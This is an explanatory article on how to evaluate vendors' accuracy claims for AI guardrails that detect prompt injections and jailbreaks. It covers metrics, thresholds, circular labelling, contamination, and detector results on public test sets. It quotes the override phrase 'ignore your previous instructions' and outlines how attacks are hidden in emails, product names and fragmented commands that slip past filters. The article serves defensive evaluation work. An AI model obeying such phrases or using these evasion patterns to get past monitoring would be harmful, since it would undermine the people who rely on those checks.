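# How to assess the safety claims that AI guardrail vendors make about their own products

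## What does a guardrail vendor claim when it says "99% caught"?

An AI guardrail is a filter that screens an AI system's inputs, its outputs, or the data its tools return, and flags or blocks some of them. Most guardrails protect applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and AI agents (programs that act for a user by searching, sending email or changing records). Companies buy guardrails to stop attacks, prevent leaks of private data, and keep abusive or dangerous text away from customers.

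Vendors sell guardrails partly on percentages. In November 2026, the web page for CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian*, a security product for AI agents, advertised 99% "Detection efficacy of prompt attacks". Mindgard, which sells AI security testing and so gains when buyers doubt such figures, says some vendors report accuracy of 95–98% or higher. These percentages are fractions, and readers can't interpret them without knowing what the vendor counted in the numerator and denominator.

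### Where a guardrail sits and what it looks for

Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform place a guardrail at four points: on the user's input, on the action an agent proposes to send to a tool, on what the tool returns, and on the final answer. For an ordinary chatbot, only the input and the answer matter. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the manual for the guardrails sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how those two checks run. The guardrail checks the user's input against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If the input fails, the user gets a preset refusal. If it passes, the guardrail checks the model's response and, if that breaks a policy, replaces it or masks the parts that do.

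Agents also need checks partway through a task. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a guardrail for agents, compares each proposed tool call with the user's request. If the user asked about the weather and the agent also proposes to wire money, the guardrail trips before the call runs.

Some guardrails match words against a list, some use a small model trained to classify text, and some ask a full language model for a verdict. The paper *guardscope* (2026), which is about runtime controls for agents, covers several open tools. Llama Guard is a dedicated classifier. NeMo Guardrails lets developers program a sequence of checks around the model. LlamaFirewall combines a jailbreak detector, a scanner for insecure code, and a check on whether the agent is still pursuing its stated goal.

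Vendors' figures mostly concern two kinds of attack, prompt injections and jailbreaks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines a prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted source, such as the application's designer. A jailbreak is an attempt by the system's own user to get around restrictions on the model's output. Injected text can also arrive indirectly, through a web page, email or document that the system reads. The security nonprofit OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running, though recorded incidents remain few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

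No filter can eliminate prompt injection, because a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The post warns buyers against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and steers them towards vendors who understand how their product reduces it. By that standard, a vendor who publishes an error rate is already doing better than one who promises no errors.

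Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 tools on November 20, 2026, five of which were open source or had an open-source edition. The sellers it lists include cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare), security and network firms such as Akamai and Fortinet, and start-ups such as Lasso Security. Larger firms have been buying the start-ups. F5 bought CalypsoAI in 2025, and Lakera Guard, one of the better-known products, is now called Check Point AI Guardrails, according to Check Point's privacy data sheet (2026).

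The people who rely on vendors' figures are mostly security teams choosing a product and developers integrating it into an application. They can run their own tests, but Lakera estimates that a full evaluation takes two to four weeks, including development time, and a team comparing five products will not do that five times. So teams often use the vendors' figures to decide which products to shortlist. Later, the company may also give the chosen vendor's figure to an auditor or regulator who asks how well it protects its system. The customers whose records the agent handles never see the figure.

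### One test, many percentages

In an invented example, a vendor tests a guardrail on 1,000 items, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless. The vendor needs a source for these labels, such as a panel of people, another model, or the method that generated the items. Testers call this source the oracle, and in medicine it is called the reference standard. The guardrail gives every item a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold, here 0.5. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and whether it was flagged.

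| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of real attacks that the guardrail flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. It is also called recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guardrail flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of attacks to harmless items in the test.

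Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, which here is 90 out of 108, or 83.3%. Because the column of flagged items includes both attacks and non-attacks, precision depends on the base rate, the share of all screened items that are attacks. The base rate is 10% in this test and may be far lower in real traffic.

Accuracy is the share of all items that the guardrail got right, (90 + 882) / 1,000, or 97.2%. It is probably the least useful summary, because 900 of the 1,000 items are harmless, so a filter that never flagged anything would score 90% here while catching no attacks.

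F1 combines precision and catch rate through their harmonic mean, which sits nearer the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate) = 2 × 0.833 × 0.90 / (0.833 + 0.90) = 0.87

A product needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. But F1 does not include the 882 harmless items that the product correctly let through, so it cannot replace the false-positive rate.

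Now leave the guardrail and the 1,000 items alone and move only the threshold.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught (of 100) | 70 | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless items flagged (of 900) | 2 | 18 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Precision | 97.2% | 83.3% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 97.2% | 90.9% |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

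A vendor with this product could truthfully advertise "99% caught", "97% accurate" and "only 0.2% false positives", but no single setting achieves all three. The setting that catches 99% also flags one in ten harmless items, so a customer-service chatbot using it would refuse a tenth of the customers who made harmless requests. That setting is also only slightly more accurate than the filter that flags nothing.

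The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term in NIST's glossary, plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve, usually written ROC AUC, summarizes it in one number, but a customer runs the product at one threshold and gets the miss rate and false-positive rate at that threshold.

Commercial products let customers adjust the threshold under various names. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four filter strengths: "low" blocks only content that the classifier rates harmful with high confidence, "medium" adds medium confidence, "high" adds low confidence, and "none" switches the filter off. High strength therefore means a low threshold. Firms can also use the same word in opposite ways. Lakera's levels run from L1, "lenient", to L4, "strict", which flags the most, while the start-up NeuralTrust,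 which to its credit publishes results at three thresholds, uses "strict" for the one that flags the least.

Guardrails differ in how well they detect harmful prompts, as well as in where their thresholds are set. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) tested four guardrails on about 80,000 Dutch prompts at default or near-default settings. Google's caught 84.6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15.5% of the harmless ones. Cisco's caught almost the same share, 84.3%, but flagged only 8.9% of the harmless ones, so it was the better filter on those prompts. Amazon's flagged the fewest harmless prompts, 6.9%, but caught only 32.7% of the harmful ones. With results from a single setting, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from a default that flags less and how much from a weaker detector.

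Better engineering can reduce missed violations and wrongful blocks at the same time, though not always to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string. It proves that a guard that runs as a computer program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. The theorem rules out a general promise of perfection, but it gives no error rate for any real product and does not show that guardrails fail in practice.

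### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

A reader needs eight pieces of information to repeat a vendor's test, or just to know what the result applies to. The table checks two published claims against that list: CrowdStrike's 99%, and the 98.6% catch rate that OpenAI's documentation gives for its guardrail running on the default model, GPT-4.1 mini.

| What the claim needs | CrowdStrike, 99% | OpenAI, 98.6% |
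|---|---|---|
| Product version | Product name only | Underlying model named |
| Settings | None given | Model and confidence threshold shown |
| Threshold for the figure | None given | Whichever one yields 1% false positives |
| Items tested | "Prompt attacks" | Synthetic agent conversations with tool calls |
| Who labelled them | Not stated | Not stated |
| Error on harmless items | None given | 1% |
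| Sample size | None given | 1,000, half of them attacks |
| Who ran and paid for the test | CrowdStrike ("internal benchmark testing") | OpenAI (internal dataset) |

CrowdStrike's figure may well be right, but the page gives no way to check it, and the guardrail in the invented test above also caught 99% of attacks, though few companies would put up with it. OpenAI's claim is far more useful, and it shows how much the details matter. The sample configuration in the same documentation sets the threshold at 0.7, which may not be the threshold behind the 98.6%, so a developer who copies the configuration may get different error rates. The choice of model matters more. With the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, the catch rate at 1% false positives falls from 98.6% to zero. Yet the precision OpenAI reports for nano at an 80% catch rate implies about seven false alarms among the 500 harmless conversations,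 or roughly 1.5%. A 1% limit allows five, so allowing two or three more would raise nano's catch rate from zero to 80%.

The version should be listed with a date, because cloud guardrails change without any action by the customer. AWS, for example, updates the models behind its guardrails automatically and recommends that customers keep testing. Settings can also make a product look better or worse than it is. Lakera asks evaluators not to use its default policy, which is its strictest. A tester who used it anyway would probably record more false alarms than a customer with a well-configured product sees.

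The meaning of "99% caught" depends on what was tested and what counts as caught. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for one feature and blocking of "up to 88%" of harmful content for another. The 99% measures how well a logic-based check identifies correct answers from a model, not how well it detects attacks, and "up to" marks it as the best result rather than the typical one. Lakera points out that a plain request for dangerous information is inappropriate content and not a prompt attack, so a test set that mixes the two will make a detector built only for prompt injection look worse than it is. "Caught" may also not mean blocked, because Microsoft lets customers choose whether its Prompt Shields block an attack or only annotate it, and an annotated attack still reaches the model.

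An outside tester may still have ties to a vendor. Sendín works for ML6, an AI engineering firm that sells none of the four guardrails it compared, but Sendín's biography under the results lists industry collaborations with Cisco, whose product ranked first. Readers should know about such ties and who paid for the test, even though the collaborations are not evidence of bias. A vendor's own test can also be careful work.

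A vendor can supply most of these details in a paragraph, but that may not settle four questions that affect whether the percentage means anything for the buyer. The first is who decided which items were attacks. If the vendor's own detector helped label them, an attack it cannot recognise may be labelled harmless, and the miss will not be counted. The second is who chose the items, and whether the product had already seen them or similar ones in training. The third is how many items there were, since 99 out of 100 and 9,900 out of 10,000 are both 99%. The fourth is how common attacks are in real use, where they are unlikely to make up even a tenth of traffic, let alone the half they made up in OpenAI's test.

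## Who decided which test items were attacks?

The source of a test's labels is called its oracle. An oracle is circular if it depends on the guardrail being tested or makes some of the same mistakes. A test with a circular oracle does not count some of the guardrail's mistakes.

In a hypothetical test, a language model labels the items, 200 of which are real attacks. It labels 50 of these attacks harmless, perhaps because each is spread over several harmless-looking messages. The guardrail has the same weakness and lets all 50 through. It flags 148 of the other 150, so the vendor reports a catch rate of 98.7% (148/150), but the true rate is 74% (148/200).

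The same labels would make a better product look worse. Suppose the test also contains 800 harmless items, and a rival guardrail flags 8 of them along with 40 of the 50 attacks that the labeller missed. The rival's actual false-positive rate is 1%, but the test would show 48 false alarms among 850 items labelled harmless, or 5.6%. A larger test with the same labeller would repeat both errors.

### When the product influences its own labels

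In the simplest case, a vendor collects its test attacks from messages that its own guardrail blocked for customers, so the guardrail will catch nearly all of them again. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, which occurs when the result of the test under study helps to decide the diagnosis it is checked against. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether a hand x-ray predicts surgery for a broken finger. Surgeons look at the x-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it will seem to predict surgery better than it does. The three police studies that the paper reviews had the same fault, because a roadside sobriety test served both as the test under study and as the proof of impairment.

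A guardrail can also influence test labels indirectly. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a dataset for training guardrails in which three language models voted on whether chatbot responses were safe. Its developers chose the models and prompts based on how well the labels correlated with those of WildGuard, an existing open guardrail. That may be a sensible way to make training data, but using those labels to test WildGuard would favor it.

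Human reviewers can also be biased towards a product's verdict if they see it before giving their own. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a positive result may lead the person reading the reference scan to search it more carefully for disease. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that a guardrail scored an odd email at 0.97 will probably look for an attack in it, but may pass the same email after a glance if the score was 0.03. In medicine, this is called diagnostic review bias, and hiding the product's verdict from the reviewers prevents it.

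Vendors can also inflate a score by correcting real labelling errors, if they check only the items where the product disagrees with the label. Such a review can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a guardrail disagrees with a public dataset on 60 of 1,000 items, for an accuracy of 94%. The vendor's staff review those 60 and correctly conclude that the label is wrong on 40, which raises accuracy to 98%. Nobody has reviewed the other 940 items, and on 30 of those both the guardrail and the label are wrong. The guardrail is therefore right on 910 + 40 = 950 items, or 95%, which is closer to the original figure than to the corrected one.

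Medical statisticians call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that researchers typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The FDA, the US medical regulator, works through an example of the problem in its guidance for manufacturers and its own staff, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. Some researchers now check disagreements without changing the score. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new product in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers did not reclassify any results, partly because they had used the third test only where the first two disagreed.

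### One model behind both the training labels and the test labels

A guardrail can also share a blind spot with its oracle because both learned from the same model. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes how Future AGI built its guardrail of that name by gathering public datasets, finding that many of the labels were based on keywords, and using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to review every item. Gemini changed 10,079 of the labels on 48,218 text items (20.9%), 9,738 of them from a violation to a pass. Those 48,218 items include both the training and test sets, so Protect was trained on Gemini's labels and then scored against them.

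On prompt injection, Protect reached 97.2% accuracy, against 88.5% for WildGuard and 85.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some of that lead may be real, since keyword labels are poor and Gemini's corrections may well be better. But some of it may come from Protect having learned Gemini's view of borderline cases, which the other models had no chance to learn. The Protect paper leaves Gemini out of the comparison because Gemini supplied the labels. The same reason applies, less strongly, to Protect, which was trained on Gemini's answers. To its credit, the paper reports how many labels changed and in which direction. It also describes audits of samples of the changes, but gives no error rate. Scoring the models again on labels from people who had not seen Gemini's would show how much of the lead depends on Gemini.

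In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models vote on the labels for a Chinese-language guardrail's training and test sets, with a fifth model breaking ties. One of the four was a version of Qwen3, the Alibaba model they built the guardrail on. CHILLGuard's largest version scored an F1 of 89.8 on this test set, about 16 points ahead of PolyGuard, another open guardrail. On five prompt datasets from other researchers, its lead over PolyGuard averaged about 9 points. CHILLGuard is probably the better filter for Chinese prompts, but its developers' own test overstates its lead. Possible reasons are that the same models labelled both the training and test sets, and that the test set was built around CHILLGuard's own categories of harm.

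In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues measured this kind of favouritism directly in chatbots by training small "student" models on answers written by larger ones, then having the larger models judge the students. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and judges, the win rate each judge gave its own student was on average 23.6% above the mean of the rates the two judges gave that student. The effect fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when it came from another series by the same company. It was close to zero for one pair of judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

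The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing. Much of the bias seems to have come from style and formatting, because it shrank when the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove those features. Guardrails mostly return verdicts, which have little style to imitate, so these percentages don't apply to them. However, a guardrail can inherit its teacher's boundary between harmless and harmful content.

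Adding more models to the jury helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such error. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, here 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

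effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At the same correlation, a jury of four would provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent votes. That correlation was not measured on safety labelling, where it could be higher or lower. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. A unanimous jury is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

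### When reviewers check only what the guardrail flagged

A vendor with live customers may have data from real traffic. Suppose its guardrail screens 100,000 messages and flags 500, and analysts confirm that 450 of those are attacks. The precision is 450/500, or 90%, and that figure is sound if the analysts are competent. But the vendor can't calculate the catch rate, because nobody has checked the other 99,500 messages. If the vendor assumes they were all harmless, it will report that the guardrail caught 450 out of 450 attacks.

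Medical researchers call this partial verification. *Diagnostic value of C-reactive protein to rule out infectious complications* reviews studies of a blood test for infection after abdominal surgery. In most of them, doctors scanned only patients with raised markers or other signs of trouble, and followed the rest to see whether they fell ill. A vendor does something similar if it counts a miss only when a customer complains. Successful attacks that nobody notices then count as harmless messages.

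The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged messages. If reviewers check 2,000 of them and find 4 attacks, the rate is 0.2%. At that rate, the 99,500 unflagged messages would include about 199 missed attacks, so the estimated catch rate is 450 / (450 + 199), or 69%.

Four attacks are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.51%, which means between 54 and 509 missed attacks and a catch rate between 47% and 89%. Checking 20,000 messages and finding 40 attacks would narrow the range to 62–76%, but nearly all of those messages would be harmless, and the amount of reading is probably why vendors seldom offer such a figure. Even the smaller check rules out a catch rate of 100%, or the 98.7% in the earlier example. Either check works only if the reviewers can recognise the attacks that the guardrail missed, so a model that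 tends to miss the same attacks would not be a suitable reviewer.

### The DKnownAI comparison

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is a vendor's comparison of DKnownAI Guard with products from Lakera, AWS and Microsoft. Vendor relabelling, small margins and the choice of threshold all matter when interpreting its results. The team drew 1,018 items at random from eight public datasets whose creators had labelled every item malicious or harmful. Reviewers then relabelled the items, marking 852 as harmful and 166 as harmless. The last row of the table adds up the published counts to show how the products would have done under the original labels.

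| | DKnownAI | Lakera | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 852 relabelled harmful | 822 (96.5%) | 812 (95.3%) | 743 (87.2%) | 715 (83.9%) |
| Let through, of 166 relabelled harmless | 150 (90.4%) | 145 (87.3%) | 149 (89.8%) | 142 (85.5%) |
| Flagged, of all 1,018 | 838 (82.3%) | 833 (81.8%) | 760 (74.7%) | 739 (72.6%) |

The relabelling raised every product's catch rate by 11 to 14 points and left their order unchanged, so it did not put the vendor in first place on that measure. But it could have decided the false-positive comparison. The original datasets contained no harmless items, so that part of the test consists entirely of items that the vendor's reviewers decided were not real threats "in real business scenarios". DKnownAI let through 150 of these items and AWS let through 149. If the reviewers had kept the original label on one item that AWS flagged and DKnownAI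 let through, the two products would have tied.

The lead over Lakera on harmful items is ten out of 852, or 1.2 percentage points. A reader can't judge whether that is more than labelling noise without knowing how often two reviewers disagreed. Li and colleagues give no agreement figure and don't say how many reviewers there were. They also don't say whether the reviewers were blind to the products' verdicts, although they list the relabelling before running the products, which is the right order.

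The vendor also decided what counted as a block for each of its competitors' products. It counted a Microsoft content warning at any severity above zero, any AWS filter that triggered, and a Lakera detection only when Lakera's confidence was high. This doesn't look like rigging, since counting every Microsoft warning above zero should have raised Microsoft's catch rate, and Microsoft still came last. But counting Lakera's less confident detections could have raised its catch rate above DKnownAI's, though with more false alarms.

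We can discuss all this only because Li and colleagues disclosed so much. They named their sources, published counts as well as percentages, and explained how they converted each product's output. They had every item reviewed, not just the ones that DKnownAI got "wrong". They also warned that the harmless items were borderline cases, so false-positive rates on ordinary traffic should be lower, and acknowledged that even the best product wrongly blocked about 10% of them. The results are decent evidence that DKnownAI and Lakera caught more of these attacks than the other two did at the chosen settings, but they don't show which of the four is least likely to block harmless items.

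### How far model-made labels differ from human ones

In checks from 2025 and 2026, safety labels by language models differed from human labels on roughly 8% to 22% of items. Agreement was highest in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), where a vote of five models matched the majority of three trained annotators on 92.2% of 500 responses. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which covers harmful text and images, automatic labels matched the human majority on 86% of captions and 81% of pictures.

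Raw agreement can overstate a labeller's reliability when most items belong to one class. If two people each call 90% of items harmful at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's verdicts on 100 counselling dialogues agreed with those of two experts 78–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

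The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model judge's labels for 500 responses from audio models with labels from people who hadn't seen the judge's. The labels matched for 90.8% of the responses. In 43 of the 46 disagreements, people labeled the response safe and the judge labeled it unsafe, apparently because the topic sounded dangerous.

The model labelled 226 responses unsafe, and the human labellers agreed on 183 of them. If the model's labels were used to test an output filter, one that matched the human labels on every item would get a catch rate of 81% (183/226), while one that copied the model's mistakes would get 100%.

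Errors also cluster by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A bank should therefore trust model-made labels less than an overall agreement rate suggests.

### What makes an oracle acceptable

Vendors who use model-made labels can reasonably argue that people disagree too. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, using prompts that were hard for a classifier. Kappa between the human annotators was only 0.55, and their labels matched the dataset's original ones on 72% of prompts. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary prompts. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges agreed with three human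 annotators at least as well as the humans agreed with one another, on a sample of 80.

Labelling with models is also much cheaper. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that using models to label harmful election posts cut costs with results comparable to human annotation, and that crowd workers' demographics influenced their labels. Paying three experts to read 400,000 training prompts would be impractical and unnecessary. Expert labelling is more practical for a test set, which is far smaller, and more important, because the test labels determine the advertised figure.

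The defence shows that human labels can be inaccurate, but it doesn't answer the charge of circularity, which is about independence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for infections at the roots of teeth, distinguishes accuracy from independence. A 3D scan read without seeing the ordinary x-ray is independent of that x-ray, but it still misses about a tenth of the disease. Similarly, a panel of outsiders may make more mistakes than a vendor's own experts and still be a better source of labels, because the outsiders' mistakes have less reason to match the product's. A model unrelated to the guardrail can also be more independent than the vendor's staff. Errors unrelated to any product make a comparison less precise, but they don't systematically favour the company that ran it.

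For that reason, it can be better to leave a public dataset's flawed labels unchanged than to have a vendor fix them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test set for prompt-injection detectors, keeps its sources' original labels and warns that some errors may remain.

The most reliable labels come from how the tester made the item. A tester who inserts an attack into an email knows it is there, so nobody has to judge whether the email contains one. Items can still be mislabelled when the labels are recorded. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed agents' tool calls with and without the attack and compared the outputs, because searching only for the attack's text would have mislabelled some items.

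Testers can also label an attack by what it achieved. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses records from a public challenge in which contestants attacked an email assistant. The records show whether each attempt got past the defences, called a tool and sent the right content to the right address. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded completely. Such labels are objective, but they only show whether an attack worked on one assistant. A buyer may also want the guardrail to catch attempts that failed there but might work elsewhere.

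Many items need judgement, such as a borderline request for medical advice. At least two people should label each of these without seeing the product's verdict or each other's labels. If the product's output contains information that the reviewers need, they can record a first label without it and a second after seeing it. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial of bowel scans, describes this staged approach but rejects it as too slow for a large study. A guardrail vendor could use it on a few hundred items.

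Vendors can take this kind of care. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces a test of whether models can tell vulnerable code from safe code, which is a different task from a guardrail's. Reviewers examined each label without seeing one another's work or the reasoning behind the original label. If a label was still disputed, AWS moved the item out of the scored set instead of relabeling it. People then checked 100 randomly chosen items and found no errors. Dropping disputed items may make the test easier than real use, so a vendor that does this should say how many it dropped.

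Finally, the vendor should publish how often its labellers disagreed and, ideally, each product's score with the disputed items counted first as attacks and then as harmless. If the labellers disagreed on 5% of the items and two guardrails score one point apart, which one ranks higher may depend on who settled the disputes.

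## Does a score on the vendor's test set carry over to other inputs?

A score on the vendor's test set often does not carry over to other inputs. In October 2026, Liu tested PIGuard, an open prompt-injection detector, with its threshold set so that it flagged 1% of harmless items. It caught 95.1% of the attacks in one public test set and 2.1% in another. Even if every label is correct, a catch rate therefore describes how a product performs on a particular test set. A buyer needs to know how the vendor's test items differ from the text the buyer's system will handle, and whether the developers trained the product on the test items or similar ones.

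### Easy attacks and easy harmless items

A guardrail's catch rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of blunt attacks, such as "ignore your previous instructions", and 50% of disguised ones. If 95% of the vendor's test attacks are blunt, the catch rate is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 96.6%. For a customer whose attackers disguise half of their attempts, the same product would catch 74.5%.

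The mix of harmless items matters in the same way. A filter that never flags recipes or questions about the weather may still flag many emails from a company's IT department, because those emails legitimately tell people to reset passwords and disregard earlier messages.

A test's measured accuracy can depend on which cases a study includes, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias. A blood test looks more accurate in a study that compares very ill patients with healthy volunteers than in a clinic, where doctors need it for people with mild or confusing symptoms. A vendor that writes its own test items can cause spectrum bias without meaning to, because the attacks its engineers think of first are probably the ones they built the product to stop.

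*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) shows how a test set can be too easy to reveal a weakness. AgentTrust is a filter for the commands that AI agents try to run. One of its components decodes disguised commands, such as a delete command split into fragments that the computer rejoins. On a set of 300 scenarios that had guided the product's development, the filter missed 5.4% of dangerous actions with or without this component. On a second set of 630 scenarios, about 95 of them disguised, switching the component off raised the share of missed actions from 6.4% to 15.7%. The smaller set had too few disguised commands to show whether the product could handle them.

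*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports a larger effect for LLM Guard, a toolkit whose injection scanner runs a model from the security firm Protect AI. With false positives held to 5%, the scanner caught 33% of the attacks in an ordinary public collection. It caught only 0.3%, or one attack in 339, in another collection whose harmless prompts deliberately contain words like "ignore" and "system". Holding false positives to 5% on those prompts requires a threshold so high that almost every attack scores below it.

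The attacks in the two collections also differ, so the harmless prompts may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary traffic contains fewer harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so the 0.3% figure does not predict a customer's results. But a vendor that tests only on plainly harmless text will not learn how its product handles such prompts.

### Training on the test

Contamination is overlap between a product's training data and its test data, most plainly when the same items are in both. Yang wrote the 630 scenarios after settling the product's rules, as is proper. But when a scenario exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. The published accuracy of 96.7% therefore includes items that the product passed only after Yang added rules for them. The paper discloses this and does not claim that the result holds for new commands. The score before those additions would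 be more useful to a buyer, but the paper does not give it.

Even after a developer removes exact copies of training items from the test set, the test can resemble the training data more closely than a customer's traffic will. This happens when the developer splits one collection at random, trains on one part and tests on the other, because both parts share the same writers, templates and formatting.

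*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a classifier's score can rise when its training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin, who works for the AI security company Zenity, gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of four language models. When tested on prompts from the datasets it was trained on, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B reached an ROC AUC of 0.996, which means it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item in about 996 of 1,000 pairs.

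Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the classifier put 88 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order. Across the four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One likely reason scores don't carry over is that datasets have recognisable styles. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main results contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so for those datasets, knowing the source is enough to tell whether a prompt is an attack. A detector can learn that text resembling Enron's emails is harmless without learning anything about attacks.

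Such shortcuts are probably not the whole explanation. When Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets with a real mixture of attacks and harmless prompts.

There is no standard amount that a buyer can subtract from an advertised score to predict performance on other inputs. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one dataset and by 25.4 on another, from 94.5% to 69.1%. The result can also depend on the underlying model. When an entire dataset of attacks on agents was left out of training, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of those attacks, and the one built on a small Qwen model caught none.

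Akinrele and Gowda saw a similar decline in a detector they trained on 694 prompts. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 55% of the attacks among new prompts from the same collections as its training data, and 44%, 11% and 10% in three other test sets.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the product, so only the vendor can do it for a commercial guardrail. It will also understate the drop in score a customer should expect on their own inputs if the remaining datasets closely resemble the one left out.

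### Fifteen detectors on three test sets

Fomin built classifiers for an experiment, whereas Liu tested fifteen detectors that developers can download, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Two of the test sets came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, collections of simulated tasks for AI agents. Each task includes the correct sequence of tool calls, such as looking up a bank transaction or a customer's order.

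Liu ran these calls without a language model to collect harmless outputs, then planted attacks in the simulated data, repeated the calls, and labelled the outputs that changed as attacks. τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu put them in product names, which an outside seller could write. The third test set was BIPIA, a public benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

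For each detector and test set, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items, then counted the attacks it caught. This slightly favours the detectors, because a customer has to choose the threshold in advance. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors, and the last two columns give their false-positive rates at their default thresholds.

| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
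|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

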